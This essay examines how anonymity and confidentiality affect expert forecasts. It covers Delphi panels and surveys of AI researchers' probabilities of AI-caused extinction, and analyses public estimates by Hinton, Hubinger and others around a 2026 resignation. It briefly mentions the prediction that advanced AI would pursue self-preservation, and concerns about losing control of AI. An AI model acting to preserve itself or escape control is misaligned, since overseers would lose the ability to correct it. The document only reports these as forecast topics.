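McLeod (2000), in *Anonymity and consensus in computer-supported group decision making*, asked groups to reach a joint decision by computer, with or without names. Anonymity had no significant effect on how many groups reached consensus. But anonymous members, who could not rely on their reputations, wrote more persuasive messages, put more effort into managing the discussion, and found ways to label each other.

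Single experiments with groups are often too small to detect a modest effect, since each group counts as one observation. Postmes and Lea, in *Social processes and group decision making* (2000), therefore combined 12 experiments on anonymity in computer-supported groups, with 1,432 participants in 332 groups. Most of them simply attached names to messages or left them off. A positive correlation means that anonymous groups scored higher:

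| Outcome | Experiments | Groups | Correlation with anonymity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the decision | 8 | 220 | −0.02 |
| Number of original solutions | 10 | 298 | 0.12 |
| Total number of comments | 9 | 197 | 0.17 |
| Number of critical remarks | 6 | 160 | 0.51 |
| Satisfaction | 7 | 223 | −0.01 |
| Members' rating of the system's effectiveness | 3 | 65 | −0.28 |

Anonymous groups made many more critical remarks, but their decisions were no better. The 95% confidence interval for decision quality runs from −0.14 to 0.12, so anonymity may improve decisions slightly but is unlikely to improve them much. The result for solutions is also compatible with no effect.

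The extra criticism made no difference, which is odd because criticism ought to help a group find mistakes. Seating may be part of the explanation, since the increase was large when group members sat within sight of each other (a correlation of 0.68) and small when they did not (0.19). None of the experiments recorded what people were criticising. Postmes and Lea suspect that some were annoyed at having to type anonymous messages to people sitting nearby, in which case their remarks were about the system. Criticism can still be useful in some tasks. Connolly, Jessup and Valacich (1990), in *Effects of Anonymity and Evaluative Tone on Idea Generation in Computer-Mediated Groups*, planted a member in each group who wrote either supportive or critical comments. The anonymous groups with a critic produced the most original solutions.

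These groups were mostly strangers who met for 30 or 40 minutes, often to brainstorm, so they had little fear for anonymity to remove. Anonymity could matter more on a panel where a junior scientist has to disagree with someone who will later review her grant application. The experiments give no reason to expect anonymity to improve forecasts in general, but they hardly test panels like this one, where it seems most needed.

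### Following people one cannot identify

Anonymity can protect an expert from being punished for an unusual answer, but she still sees what the majority thinks. In Girard, Pavlov and Wilson (2016), *Networked crowds answer tricky questions poorly*, 52 students answered five questions ten times each. After each round they saw how many of the people connected to them had chosen each answer, but not who had chosen what. A correct answer earned ten tokens, a wrong one earned nothing, and "I am not sure" earned six. Someone who believes an answer is right with probability *p* can expect 10*p* tokens from giving it, which is more than the six for "I am not sure" only when *p* is above 60%.

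About 90% of the students who first answered a question correctly kept that answer in later rounds. About half of those who first said they were unsure had the right answer by the last round, compared with about a quarter of those who started with the wrong answer. The result depended heavily on the question. Two of the questions were logic puzzles on which many people make the same mistake, and on questions like these the feedback could spread the mistake. Students who admitted uncertainty learned from the group, but they couldn't tell whether the majority knew the answer or had made the common mistake.

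The students in Girard and colleagues' experiment earned money only for their own answers and could not gain anyone's approval, so they probably followed the majority because they took it as evidence. Deutsch and Gerard's students also gave in to a wrong majority when they sat behind partitions, though somewhat less often than face to face. Anonymity cannot prevent this informational influence, and it should not. No group in Girard and colleagues' experiment could see names, so we cannot tell from their experiment how much stronger the influence would have been if names had been visible.

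Hiding names may even strengthen a group's influence. Postmes and Lea argue that anonymity makes people less accountable to the group, which frees them to ignore opinions they reject. But it also hides the differences between individuals, so members see themselves and each other more as representatives of the group. If they identify with that group, they follow its norms more closely because they see those norms as their own.

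If an economist on an anonymous panel knows the other members only as "economists", she will take the panel's answer of 5% as what economists think. She may find it easier to disagree if she can see that the answer comes mainly from three people at one bank whose methods she distrusts. But an economist who considers herself an outsider on the panel never wanted to share its view, and anonymity lets her say so safely. On this theory, anonymity helps least among like-minded colleagues, where a shared mistake is most likely to go unnoticed.

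The managers with pen names fit this theory, since they were colleagues in a conservative company and became more cautious. A story that Postmes and Lea repeat from an experiment in which anonymous groups "degenerated into complete silliness" also fits. One member wrote silly comments, a second joined in, and a third begged them to get back to work, then gave up and joined them. However, the 12 pooled experiments do not test the theory. It explains why anonymity might have different effects in different groups, so it is easy to fit to mixed results afterwards.

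### Costs of hiding the author

When answers are anonymous, panelists cannot give more weight to those from the people who know most. This matters because expertise affects how well Delphi works. Rowe and Wright cite a study of computing staff and naval personnel whose accuracy improved over the rounds on questions from their own field and got worse on other questions. In Boje and Murnighan's experiment, students tried to make up for the missing information by mentioning that they had taken an astronomy course or handled money in a bank. Nobody on an anonymous panel can check such claims, so people can exaggerate them without penalty.

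Although panellists are anonymous to one another, the facilitator can still use information about their expertise. In a study by Larreché and Moinpour that Rowe and Wright describe, averaging only the best experts' estimates improved accuracy when an outside measure identified those experts, but not when they were chosen by their own confidence. Cooke's classical model also relies on such a measure. For most forecasts no good measure of expertise exists, and Rowe and Wright recommend weighting estimates equally.

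Panellists may also mistake one person for several. If a panellist reads three objections to her forecast, it matters whether they came from three people or one. Giving each participant a number or pen name solves this without revealing anyone's identity. One of the experiments that Postmes and Lea pooled compared messages marked only with a terminal number to messages with no mark, and the groups without marks produced more ideas. Such labels may therefore help readers interpret contributions but also discourage people from making them.

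Anonymous panelists may make less effort. Dalkey recommends Delphi partly because filling in a questionnaire is much less work than attending a conference or writing a paper, and because anonymity lets the members share responsibility for the result. An expert who shares responsibility with 20 unnamed others may write down the first number that occurs to her. In Tetlock's policy experiment, anonymous participants reasoned more simply than those who expected to defend their opinions to someone whose views they did not know.

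The evidence from groups is more reassuring, since the anonymous groups in Postmes and Lea's review wrote slightly more comments than the others. But a comment takes little thought, and the participants were in a laboratory, where idleness is awkward, while experts who answer by email can be idle without anyone seeing. A facilitator could reduce the problem by recording who wrote what, as in Cooke's model, and telling panellists that she may ask them to explain their reasoning.

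### When agreement means improvement

Delphi panels nearly always agree more at the end than at the beginning, but they can converge without any member's opinion improving. In *Virtuous opinion change in structured groups*, Bolger, Rowe and colleagues (2023) ask when a person's opinion changes for the better, which they call *virtuous opinion change*.

Suppose five panellists forecast how many accidents an industry will have next year. They see the median and each moves halfway towards it:

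| | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts | 2, 4, 10, 20, 40 | 6, 7, 10, 15, 25 |
| Distance between lowest and highest | 38 | 19 |
| Median | 10 | 10 |
| Average individual error if the outcome is 12 | 11.2 | 5.8 |
| Average individual error if the outcome is 40 | 24.8 | 27.4 |

The panellists' disagreement has halved, but their median forecast has not changed. If 12 accidents occur, the individual forecasts have improved a lot, though the median is no more accurate than before. If 40 occur, the panellists have become less accurate on average, mostly because the one person who was right lowered their forecast by 15 to be closer to the others.

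For the median to improve, people must respond differently. Suppose the panellist who said 10 reads a good reason for expecting 40 accidents and moves to 20, while the others move as before. The median rises to 15. Sharing reasons can therefore change the median, whereas showing panellists the average can only pull them towards the middle of the group.

In an experiment published in 1996, Rowe and Wright gave some panellists the group's averages, others only the reasons behind each other's forecasts, and others no feedback. Panellists who received reasons changed their forecasts least, but their changes tended to be improvements, and their accuracy rose most. The other panellists made larger changes that did not tend to make them more accurate, so the amount of change was a poor guide to which procedure worked best.

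Seeing the group's average can still help when people who know more change their answers less. In the RAND experiments, the median improved more often than not, even when panellists saw only a summary of the numbers. Dalkey found that how far panellists moved depended on their distance from the median and also on their distance from the true answer. They did not know the true answer, so they must have had some sense of how good their own guesses were.

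Gürçay, Mellers and Baron (2014), in *The Power of Social Influence on Estimation Accuracy*, express the same idea as a formula. A person in a group of *n* people guesses that *c* of the others will do worse on a question than she will. Her second estimate is then

(*c*/*n*) × her first estimate + (1 − *c*/*n*) × the group's median.

In a group of ten, someone who expects to be more accurate than eight of the others gives her original estimate 80% of the weight when she revises it, while someone who expects to be more accurate than only two gives hers 20%. This improves the panel's answer if the more confident people are also more accurate, but other studies have found only a weak connection between confidence and accuracy.

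Gürçay and colleagues tested how discussion affected students' estimates of quantities such as the share of Americans with a pet. Students in groups of eight to ten saw each other's first estimates and confidence, exchanged typed messages for 90 seconds, and then answered again. Their individual estimates became significantly more accurate on 12 of the 16 questions, while students who answered twice without discussion did not significantly improve on any. The groups' estimates also moved closer together on 13 or 14 questions, depending on how the researchers paid them. Agreement and accuracy mostly rose together, but on a few questions people agreed more without becoming more accurate, and they could not tell which questions those were.

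Bolger and colleagues also found that changing forecasts more often did not necessarily improve them. They varied how many other opinions people saw before revising a forecast, and how much those opinions differed. People were more likely to change their forecasts in small and large groups than in medium-sized ones, but group size did not affect the amount of virtuous change, meaning change that improved a forecast.

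When a question will not resolve for decades, readers can judge a panel's forecasts only by how closely they agree. Close agreement in the first round is some evidence of accuracy. In the RAND experiments, questions on which people initially disagreed more tended to have larger errors, although the correlation was only 0.26. Close agreement in the last round is weaker evidence, because feedback between rounds produces some of it whether or not the forecasts are accurate. Agreement also increases if panellists with unusual views tire of explaining themselves and leave, even if nobody changes their mind. Facilitators can help readers judge how strong this evidence is by publishing the forecasts from the first and last rounds, the reasons people gave for changing theirs, and the number who left.

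## Surveys that promise AI researchers confidentiality

Organisers of AI surveys usually don't publish participants' names, though some release every individual answer. In a Delphi study, the facilitator hides panellists' identities from each other. Analysts who estimate the risks of reactors, dams and volcanoes often use Cooke's classical model instead, under which participants' names are public but only reviewers can see who gave which answer.

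### Cooke's rule as a benchmark

An engineer at a reactor manufacturer might believe that a valve fails ten times as often as the company says. If her name appeared beside her estimate, her employer could punish her for it and a lawyer could read it out in court. Under Cooke's rule she can give her real estimate, and readers can still see that the panel included someone from the manufacturer. Reviewers can also check that the analysts copied her answers correctly and weighted them by the stated method.

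The rule has drawbacks. Readers who distrust the manufacturer cannot discount her estimate, because they don't know which one is hers. On a panel of eight, colleagues may easily guess who gave the one extreme answer, so the expert with the most unusual opinion gets the least protection. The record could leak, and an expert who fears a leak has much the same reason for caution as one who signs. Some experts will also refuse to join, because being listed seems to endorse a conclusion they may reject.

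Destroying the record of who gave which answer would prevent leaks, but then nobody could check who had answered, ask an expert for her reasons, or compare her confidential answer with what she says in public. For AI, the comparison matters most of these, because it is still unclear whether the same person gives different numbers to different audiences.

### Privacy terms and headline results

AI Impacts, a research group, has run the Expert Survey on Progress in AI four times since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the 2023 round, for which the group invited researchers who had published at six leading AI venues in the previous year. The group then released all the individual answers with the names removed, according to the forum post *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*. The organisers must have known who had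 taken part, since they compared participants with people who had not replied, so the answers were confidential rather than strictly anonymous.

AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024 but does not appear to have published the results. In July 2025, Katja Grace, who leads the project, said they should be out soon, replying to a request for more recent evidence (AlexChalk, 2025, *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*).

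In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) report a larger survey from the summer of 2024. They asked an open question about what worried researchers most, and deliberately avoided probabilities. The article quotes some replies without names.

In May 2021, Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies how advanced AI could go catastrophically wrong, sent a much smaller survey to people who worked on long-term risks from AI. He asked how likely the future was to be drastically worse than it could have been, first because humanity had done too little technical safety research, and then because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them wanted. Respondents could name their employer or leave that blank.

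| Survey | Invited | Answered | Individual answers published | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2023 | About 20,000 | 2,778 | All, without names | Median of 5% or 10% for outcomes like human extinction, depending on the question |
| O'Donovan and colleagues, 2024 | 99,516 | 4,260 | Sample comments, without names | 3% named existential risk as their greatest worry |
| Bensinger, 2021 | About 117 | 44 | All, without names, some with employers | Medians of 20% and 30% for his two questions |

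For *AI and the Future of National Security*, its 2026 survey of national security professionals, IST promised to keep answers "strictly confidential" and reported only combined figures and a few unattributed quotes. AI Impacts releases more, so anyone can reanalyse its data, and with 2,778 respondents this probably exposes few people. Bensinger's respondents were easier to identify. His charts show each person's pair of answers as a point coloured by employer, and only five respondents gave MIRI as their employer. Anyone who had discussed the subject with those five could probably guess which point was whose.

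Two other projects asked experts about the same dangers under different conditions. Severin Field's survey of 111 AI experts, published in 2025, found that 78% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance of human extinction from AI by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Tournament participants exchanged arguments in teams before settling on an answer, which made them somewhat accountable to each other, unlike survey respondents. The institute has since set up a standing panel of AI experts who answer new questions at regular intervals.

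### Three sources of a gap

Suppose 100 researchers answer a confidential survey and give an average probability of 20% for some catastrophe. Ten of them have also published estimates, which average 10%. From these averages, publicity appears to halve the probability people are willing to state.

The organiser looks up the ten people in her records and finds that their confidential answers averaged 14%. So six points of the ten-point gap arose because people with lower estimates were more likely to publish. She then confidentially asks the ten people the exact question they had answered in public, and their answers average 12%, so another two points came from the wording. Only the last two points, from 12% to 10%, can reflect a difference in what the same people report to different audiences.

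An organiser who keeps a record of who said what, as under Cooke's rule, can do this without exposing anyone, but outsiders who have only an anonymised spreadsheet cannot do it.

Two surveys can also get very different results when neither publishes names. The average answer to Bensinger's second question was 40%. Around the same time, Alexis Carlier, Sam Clarke and Jonas Schuett surveyed 75 researchers from an overlapping set of organisations about the chance of an existential catastrophe due to AI. The average was 23% and the median 10%, although their definition was broader and included deliberate misuse.

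Part of the difference came from who answered. Of the 27 people who told Bensinger where they worked, five were at MIRI, and those five averaged 80%. In the other survey, only one of the 43 who named an employer worked at MIRI. Without the five, Bensinger's average falls to about 35%, but most of the gap remains.

The answer forms differed as well. Bensinger asked for a probability, while Carlier and colleagues offered a list of possible answers, with 14 options below 10% and only two above 90%, which may have led respondents to think that low answers are normal. Bensinger also pointed out that some of his respondents knew he considered the risk high, and that this may have influenced them. The person who runs a confidential survey is still an audience for the answers. If two confidential surveys of similar people can differ by 17 percentage points, a difference of that size between a survey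 and a set of public statements is poor evidence that anyone is hiding their opinion.

### Who answers

Critics of the AI Impacts survey suspect that worried researchers are more likely to fill it in. About 15% of the people invited in 2023 did so, and half of the respondents put the risk at 5% or more. In the extreme case where everyone who didn't respond would have answered 0%, only about 7.5% of those invited would put the risk that high.

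Suppose, as a less extreme case, that only 30% of the researchers invited really put the risk at 5% or more. For them to make up half of the respondents, 25% of them would have to reply, compared with about 11% of everyone else. Worried researchers would have to be more than twice as likely to take part.

AI Impacts' *FAQ* gives several reasons to doubt this. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress". The organisers wrote to researchers individually, offered payment and sent many reminders, which should have brought in people with no special interest in the subject. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end, so few can have quit because the mention of extinction irritated them. About 15% of the people who looked at the questions answered none, but they could see only the first three pages, and extinction appeared only on the third.

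The best evidence comes from respondents who had thought "very little" or "a little" about the social effects of machines smarter than humans, meaning the subject had come up in conversation a few times at most. They are unlikely to have taken the survey out of concern about extinction, yet their median answer was also 5%. Only about 10% of respondents described the subject as a particular interest, so roughly 10% at most work on AI safety.

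Sceptics may also decline to take part. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined an invitation after reading the questions. "As in previous years," he said, many of the questions took the perspective of an "AI-doomer". He evidently knew the survey already, so he would have known its subject even from a vague invitation. AI Impacts replies that expanding from two venues to six in 2023 reduced the share of invited people who might have seen the survey before, and that the answers on extinction stayed about the same.

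AI Impacts mentions a tiny informal poll suggesting that about 10% of non-respondents may have refused because of their opinions, though the group thinks this unlikely. Non-respondents were 85% of those invited, so these refusers would be 8.5%. If they would all have answered 0%, and the other non-respondents resemble the people who replied, the true median would lie at about the 45th percentile of the published answers. AI Impacts says the answer at that percentile was still 5% on the extinction questions at the end of the survey. So many people answered exactly 5% that adding or removing a modest number of sceptics does not change the median.

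A median that varies little with the sample will also respond little to changes in opinion. If a tenth of the field became much more worried between two surveys, the median might stay at 5%.

The organisers could measure some kinds of selection. Women took part at about 66% of the average rate and expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad, but they were only about a tenth of the people invited. Researchers who had studied in Asia as undergraduates took part at 84% of the average rate and gave higher medians for extinction or disempowerment, so their lower participation made the results look slightly less alarming. These gaps are much smaller than the one needed to turn 30% into half. Opinion could affect participation more than gender or country does, but the opinions of people who did not reply are unknown.

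Non-response is a bigger problem for O'Donovan and colleagues' survey than for AI Impacts'. They report a response rate of 7.6%, but that counts every survey that someone started, and the 4,260 replies they analysed came from only 4.3% of the people they invited. They offered no payment, and they dropped about a fifth of the completed surveys, apparently because those respondents had not ticked "yes" on the consent form. Their sample is larger than AI Impacts', but a larger sample does not correct for bias in who chooses to reply.

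### Which question they answer

The 3% in O'Donovan and colleagues' survey and the 5% in AI Impacts' survey come from different questions and don't measure the same thing. If 100 researchers all gave AI a 5% chance of causing human extinction, all 100 might still worry most about misinformation, which they can already see happening. O'Donovan and colleagues also counted "alignment and control" as a separate worry, which another 4% named, and some of those people may have had catastrophe in mind.

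In AI Impacts' survey, Grace and colleagues found that 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from superhuman AI more likely than bad ones, but 48% of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes such as extinction. More than half of all respondents also thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern. A newspaper could use the same data to report truthfully that most AI researchers are optimistic, or that about half of them see a real chance of catastrophe.

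O'Donovan and colleagues argue that asking researchers for the chance of extinction treats them as if they had privileged access to the future, and hides how uncertain and divided they are. They add that the organisation behind the survey focuses on existential risk. Dietterich objected that some questions told respondents to assume that someone will eventually build a machine able to outperform humans at every task, which not every researcher accepts. A researcher who thinks there is a 40% chance of such a machine, and a 5% chance of extinction if it is built, puts the risk from it at 2%. The question requires her to answer 5%, which a careless reader will take as her overall estimate.

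Wording can greatly change forecasts, as other questions in the survey show. Grace and colleagues asked some people when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than humans, and asked others the same about every *occupation*. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations, although the two events should be close together. Half of the respondents named a year for a given probability, and the other half gave a probability for a given year. For tasks, the first group's forecasts reached a 50% chance after 17 years and the second group's after 34.

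The extinction questions show a similar but smaller inconsistency. Respondents who estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power for humanity, gave a median of 5%. Others, who estimated the chance that this would happen because humans could not control advanced AI, gave a median of 10%. The second event is one way for the first to happen, so it cannot be more likely. Different people answered the two questions, so the gap may be due to chance, but naming a cause may also have made the disaster easier to imagine.

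AI Impacts randomly assigned the question wordings to show how much they mattered, and the four extinction-type questions gave similar medians. But wording differences could matter more in a comparison between survey answers and public statements. One researcher may post an estimate of extinction within ten years, another an estimate of any "doom" at any time, and a third an estimate that assumes superhuman AI. The date of an estimate also matters. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the forecast for machines outperforming humans at every task moved 13 years earlier for reasons unrelated to the privacy terms.

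The two sides disagree less about how far to trust the numbers. The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, a summary by O'Donovan's team, argues that researchers' views are useful for understanding perceptions of risk, not for predicting. Grace and colleagues also warn that researchers are experts in AI and not in forecasting, and AI Impacts calls the answers rough estimates. But AI Impacts still thinks they are worth having, partly because the survey disproved the claim that nobody in AI was worried about extinction. It also argues that governments have to act on some guess, and that a thousand guesses from people who know the technology are often better than one official's unstated guess. That seems right, provided nobody treats the difference between 5% and 10% as meaningful.

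### Whether the same people answer differently

The clearest testimony that an audience changes the probabilities people state comes from someone who discussed Bensinger's results online. Twice, after talking to people who seemed likely to be put off by high probabilities, this commenter noticed having unintentionally given lower figures than usual. The figures were for transformative AI arriving within ten years rather than for catastrophe, but the same thing could presumably happen with either.

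The commenter also recalled feeling uneasy while filling in Carlier and colleagues' survey, because they were giving 65% to things they expected respected colleagues to put at 10%. They gave their real estimates anyway on the unsigned form, whereas they adjusted their figures for sceptical listeners without noticing. This is one person's memory of a few occasions, but it fits the laboratory finding that people shift their answers towards the known views of their audience.

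Bensinger suggested reasons why people with high risk estimates might not state them publicly. They may worry about sounding like prophets of doom rather than like the sober scientist who calls a risk unlikely but worth attention. They may also fear causing a panic, being accused of causing one, or having to spend their time answering objections to an unusual opinion. If he is right, publicly stated estimates should be lower on average than confidential ones, partly because the most pessimistic people publish none.

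The data available during the discussion only weakly supported Bensinger's theory that confidentiality leads researchers to state higher probabilities. His results were higher than most published estimates, as the theory predicts. But three earlier anonymous surveys, including AI Impacts' first, had produced much lower averages or medians. A commenter who had collected about 15 previous estimates found that Bensinger's survey would rank around fourth highest among them. If confidentiality alone raised estimates, the other confidential surveys should have ranked high too.

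Drawing on years of conversations in the field, Bensinger had predicted that at least 80% of safety researchers at five leading organisations would put the chance of disaster from unsolved technical problems above 10%. Of the 19 respondents in that group, 11 (58%) did. He thought opinions might have shifted since he first made the prediction in 2017. Still, he had good access to colleagues' private talk and overestimated how pessimistic their confidential answers would be, perhaps because people speak more freely about their fears to a colleague who shares them.

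Second-hand reports of researchers' private views call for caution. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and said, according to Common Dreams, that many of his industry colleagues privately fear that superhuman systems could "kill us all by the end of the decade". Even if Coxon is describing their fears accurately, a colleague who fears this could happen may give it a 2% chance or a 50% chance. People also probably confide such fears more readily to someone who is worried enough to resign.

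Nobody seems to have published a study that randomly assigned AI experts to give signed or confidential answers. The same kind of experiment would also settle the question for economists. AI Impacts already varies the wording of its questions at random and could vary the privacy terms in the same way. It would have to assign the terms after people had agreed to take part, and count those who then withdrew. Otherwise the experts most afraid of publicity would drop out of the signed group, and it would again be unclear whether the terms changed people's answers or only changed who answered.

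### Pressures that secrecy leaves in place

Researchers who know that nobody will see their names have no reason to fear ridicule, but they also have little reason to think hard about their answers. AI Impacts asks respondents to spend about 15 minutes giving dates and probabilities for many events. When Grace and colleagues asked how much slower AI progress would have been with half the funding, computing power or other inputs, they got far more answers of 0% and 100% than they expected, and they suspect that some people misunderstood the question. Many of Bensinger's respondents, most of whom work on the subject, wrote that their figures were unstable or might change if they thought for longer. One answered 50% to Bensinger's second question but added that the answer would be more like 15% on a narrower reading.

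Respondents who had hardly considered the subject gave the same median answer, 5%, as respondents as a whole. This is good evidence that worried volunteers did not produce the figure, but people may choose 5% more because it sounds like a small but respectable chance than because of anything they know about AI. Only 21% of the experts in Field's survey had heard of *instrumental convergence*, the prediction that advanced AI systems with very different goals would all pursue some of the same means, such as preserving themselves. The least worried experts were also the least familiar with such ideas, perhaps because the arguments persuade people who hear them, or because people who are already worried go looking for them. Either way, some confidential answers come from experts who have not heard the main arguments for the risk they are estimating.

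Professional economic forecasters often answer a confidential survey with the number they have already prepared for clients. Most of the 2,778 AI researchers who answered the AI Impacts survey, however, probably had no public probability of extinction to copy. Copying is a greater concern in small surveys of people who work on AI risk, because many of them have stated their views in talks or online and may repeat them.

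Confidentiality also does not remove researchers' loyalty to their field or cause. Someone who has spent 20 years in machine learning knows that newspapers will report the result as the opinion of AI researchers. She may state a low probability to protect her field's reputation and funding, even though no one will connect the answer with her. A safety researcher may state a high one because she wants governments to act.

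How much one respondent can shift a survey's result by exaggerating depends on how the organiser combines the answers. If one of Bensinger's 44 respondents had said 90% instead of 20%, the average would have risen by 1.6 percentage points, while the median would have moved little or not at all. In a survey of 2,778 people, the same exaggeration would raise the average by less than 0.03 points. A single respondent therefore has almost no reason to exaggerate when the organiser uses a median, but a median doesn't correct for a large part of the field skewing its answers in the same direction.

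Survey questions about policy openly invite researchers to take sides. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. In 2023, Grace and colleagues found that respondents disagreed about whether faster or slower progress would be better. Opinion may well have changed since then, but the two results show a change only if similar people chose between similar options. Confidentiality probably helps here, because an employee of an AI company can support a slowdown without her manager finding out. But even a confidential answer doesn't show whether she thinks a slowdown would reduce the risk or simply wants to be counted among those who asked for one.

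## AI researchers who publish a probability of catastrophe under their own names

Experts rarely give two probabilities for the same event and explain why they publish the lower one. Geoffrey Hinton did so in June 2024, when he took questions in a recorded session with METR, a group that evaluates AI models. He said he actually put the existential risk from AI above 50%, but "I don't say that because there are other people who think it's less". He offered 10% to 20% as a plausible figure that "takes into account the opinions of everybody I know".

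Hinton may have been deferring to his peers. Someone who finds that equally well-informed colleagues disagree with her has reason to suspect a mistake in her own reasoning and to move her estimate towards theirs. If Hinton did this, he reached 50% from his own arguments and lowered it to 10% to 20% to allow for the chance that he is wrong. The lower figure would be his private belief, honestly reported.

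Or he may have been conforming in what he reports. In that case he still believes the risk is above 50% and would act on that belief, but he usually gives a lower figure because the higher one would set him apart from people he respects.

His words fit both readings. "I don't say that" is about what he reports, while taking other people's opinions into account is a way of forming a belief. The setting slightly favours deference, because someone who wanted to hide the higher figure would not have given it on camera. But he may also have found it easier to share that figure with people who test AI models for dangerous abilities than with television viewers.

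### What the arithmetic can show

Suppose Hinton's own view is 50%, his colleagues' view is 5%, and he states 15%. If he took a weighted average of the two views and gave his own a weight of *w*, then 0.50*w* + 0.05(1 − *w*) = 0.15, so *w* is about 0.22.

Forecasters often average *log-odds* instead. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, so 50% is 1 to 1, 15% is 3 to 17, and 5% is 1 to 19. The log-odds are the natural logarithms of these ratios: 0, −1.73 and −2.94. Equal distances on this scale correspond to equally strong evidence, so moving from 1% to 2% takes about as much evidence as moving from 50% to 67%, because both roughly double the odds. Hinton's own view of 50% has log-odds of 0 and adds nothing to the total, so −2.94(1 − *w*) = −1.73, and *w*, the weight on his own view, is about 0.41.

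The same calculation for his whole published range gives these weights:

| Stated probability | Weight on own view, simple average | Weight on own view, log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.11 | 0.25 |
| 15% | 0.22 | 0.41 |
| 20% | 0.33 | 0.53 |

He gave his own opinion between a ninth and just over half of the weight, depending on the method and the stated figure. These weights do not show whether he believes the result. Someone whose colleagues persuaded him to move from 50% to 15% would produce the same three numbers as someone who said 15% to avoid an argument. Even a very low weight would not prove conformity, since someone who considers himself one of ten equally good judges should give his own view a weight of only 0.1.

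Hinton's figure that allows for his colleagues' opinions is more useful to someone who can consult only him. Someone collecting many experts' estimates needs the figure he reached alone, because adjusting for colleagues' opinions can hide disagreement. If two experts at 50% and 5% both adopt the simple average of their views, each will say 27.5%, and nobody who hears them will know that they disagree.

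Other people often choose which of Hinton's estimates the listener hears. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on the companion site to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, quotes only his "more than 50 percent". The Axios article *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* gives only his 10% to 20%.

Hinton has since stayed close to the lower range. Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* reports an interview in which he put the chance of catastrophic harm at 20% within 20 years and called such numbers "all just gut feelings". In September 2026 he told the BBC that 10% seemed a "not unreasonable" estimate of the risk of human extinction (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*). If the risk were the same in every decade, 20% over 20 years would mean about 10.6% over ten, so the two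 figures may be consistent. But he commits himself to less by calling someone else's estimate reasonable than by offering his own.

### A resignation and a reply

Hinton was speaking to the BBC during an uproar over the resignation of Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic. On 8 September 2026 Coxon announced on X that he was leaving the industry. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) explains that Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate to the pressure they were under, though he did not call it fake. He said researchers could see the danger but carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped. Fortune (2026) adds that he thought Anthropic's staff understood the risks well, while OpenAI's had not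 "deeply internalized the civilizational stakes".

Coxon gave no probability, but he described how insiders talk about the danger. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes him as saying that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" but express fear in private. If so, they adjust their public statements to fit in, and those statements understate how dangerous they believe AI is.

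Evan Hubinger replied that Coxon was right and estimated the chance of catastrophe within the next decade at more than 10%. He wrote that "we" believe AI could kill all humans, but gave the number as his own. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. According to City AM's *Anthropic touts 'strongest safeguards' as AI warning dogs IPO push*, he stressed that current models posed little risk. He was worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build ever more capable successors.

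Hubinger committed himself to being alarmed, but his figure has no upper limit, so it is consistent with a belief of 11% or 60%.

Another Anthropic researcher, Samuel Marks, wrote that extinction or something similarly bad could happen in the next few years, and that more senior employees were generally more concerned. Axios thought it reckless not to take such people seriously, because they see models before the public does. But *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that most of the company's early employees came from the AI safety community. Anthropic has since grown to more than 5,000 people. If early employees tend to hold the senior posts, senior staff may be more concerned because they were already more worried when they joined.

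Coxon's post passed 150 million views, according to The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*. Paul Christiano, a former US government AI safety official who was joining the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation, wrote that he now saw a "meaningful risk" of losing control of AI in the very near term. Julie Steele, who works on safety at OpenAI, said in a personal capacity that the industry needed to slow down. Emil Michael, the US Defense Department's chief technology officer, dismissed the warning as a doom loop. The AI researcher Gary Marcus also rejected it, saying he took cyberattacks and disinformation seriously but knew of no realistic way for AI to kill everyone.

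### Blunder, marketing or irresponsibility

Anthropic was about to go public at a valuation that Axios said could reach $2 trillion, so many people took Hubinger's post for either a "nightmare communications gaffe" or deliberate "fear marketing". Peter Hall, in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*, said no public relations team would have approved it. If the post was a blunder, its number is better evidence of what Hubinger believes, because someone who didn't consider the consequences of publishing a number probably didn't adjust it to suit them.

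The accusation that warnings about AI are marketing predates the episode. Andrew Ng wrote in *The Psychology of AI Doom* (2025) that some entrepreneurs had "used the supposed dangers of their technology to gin up investor interest". The idea is that a technology powerful enough to end the world must also be powerful enough to make money. Ng added that large AI companies had pushed governments to regulate their competitors heavily.

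Coxon told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had left two months before he would have received any Anthropic shares, and so had nothing to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He still held shares in OpenAI, but he had accused OpenAI as well.

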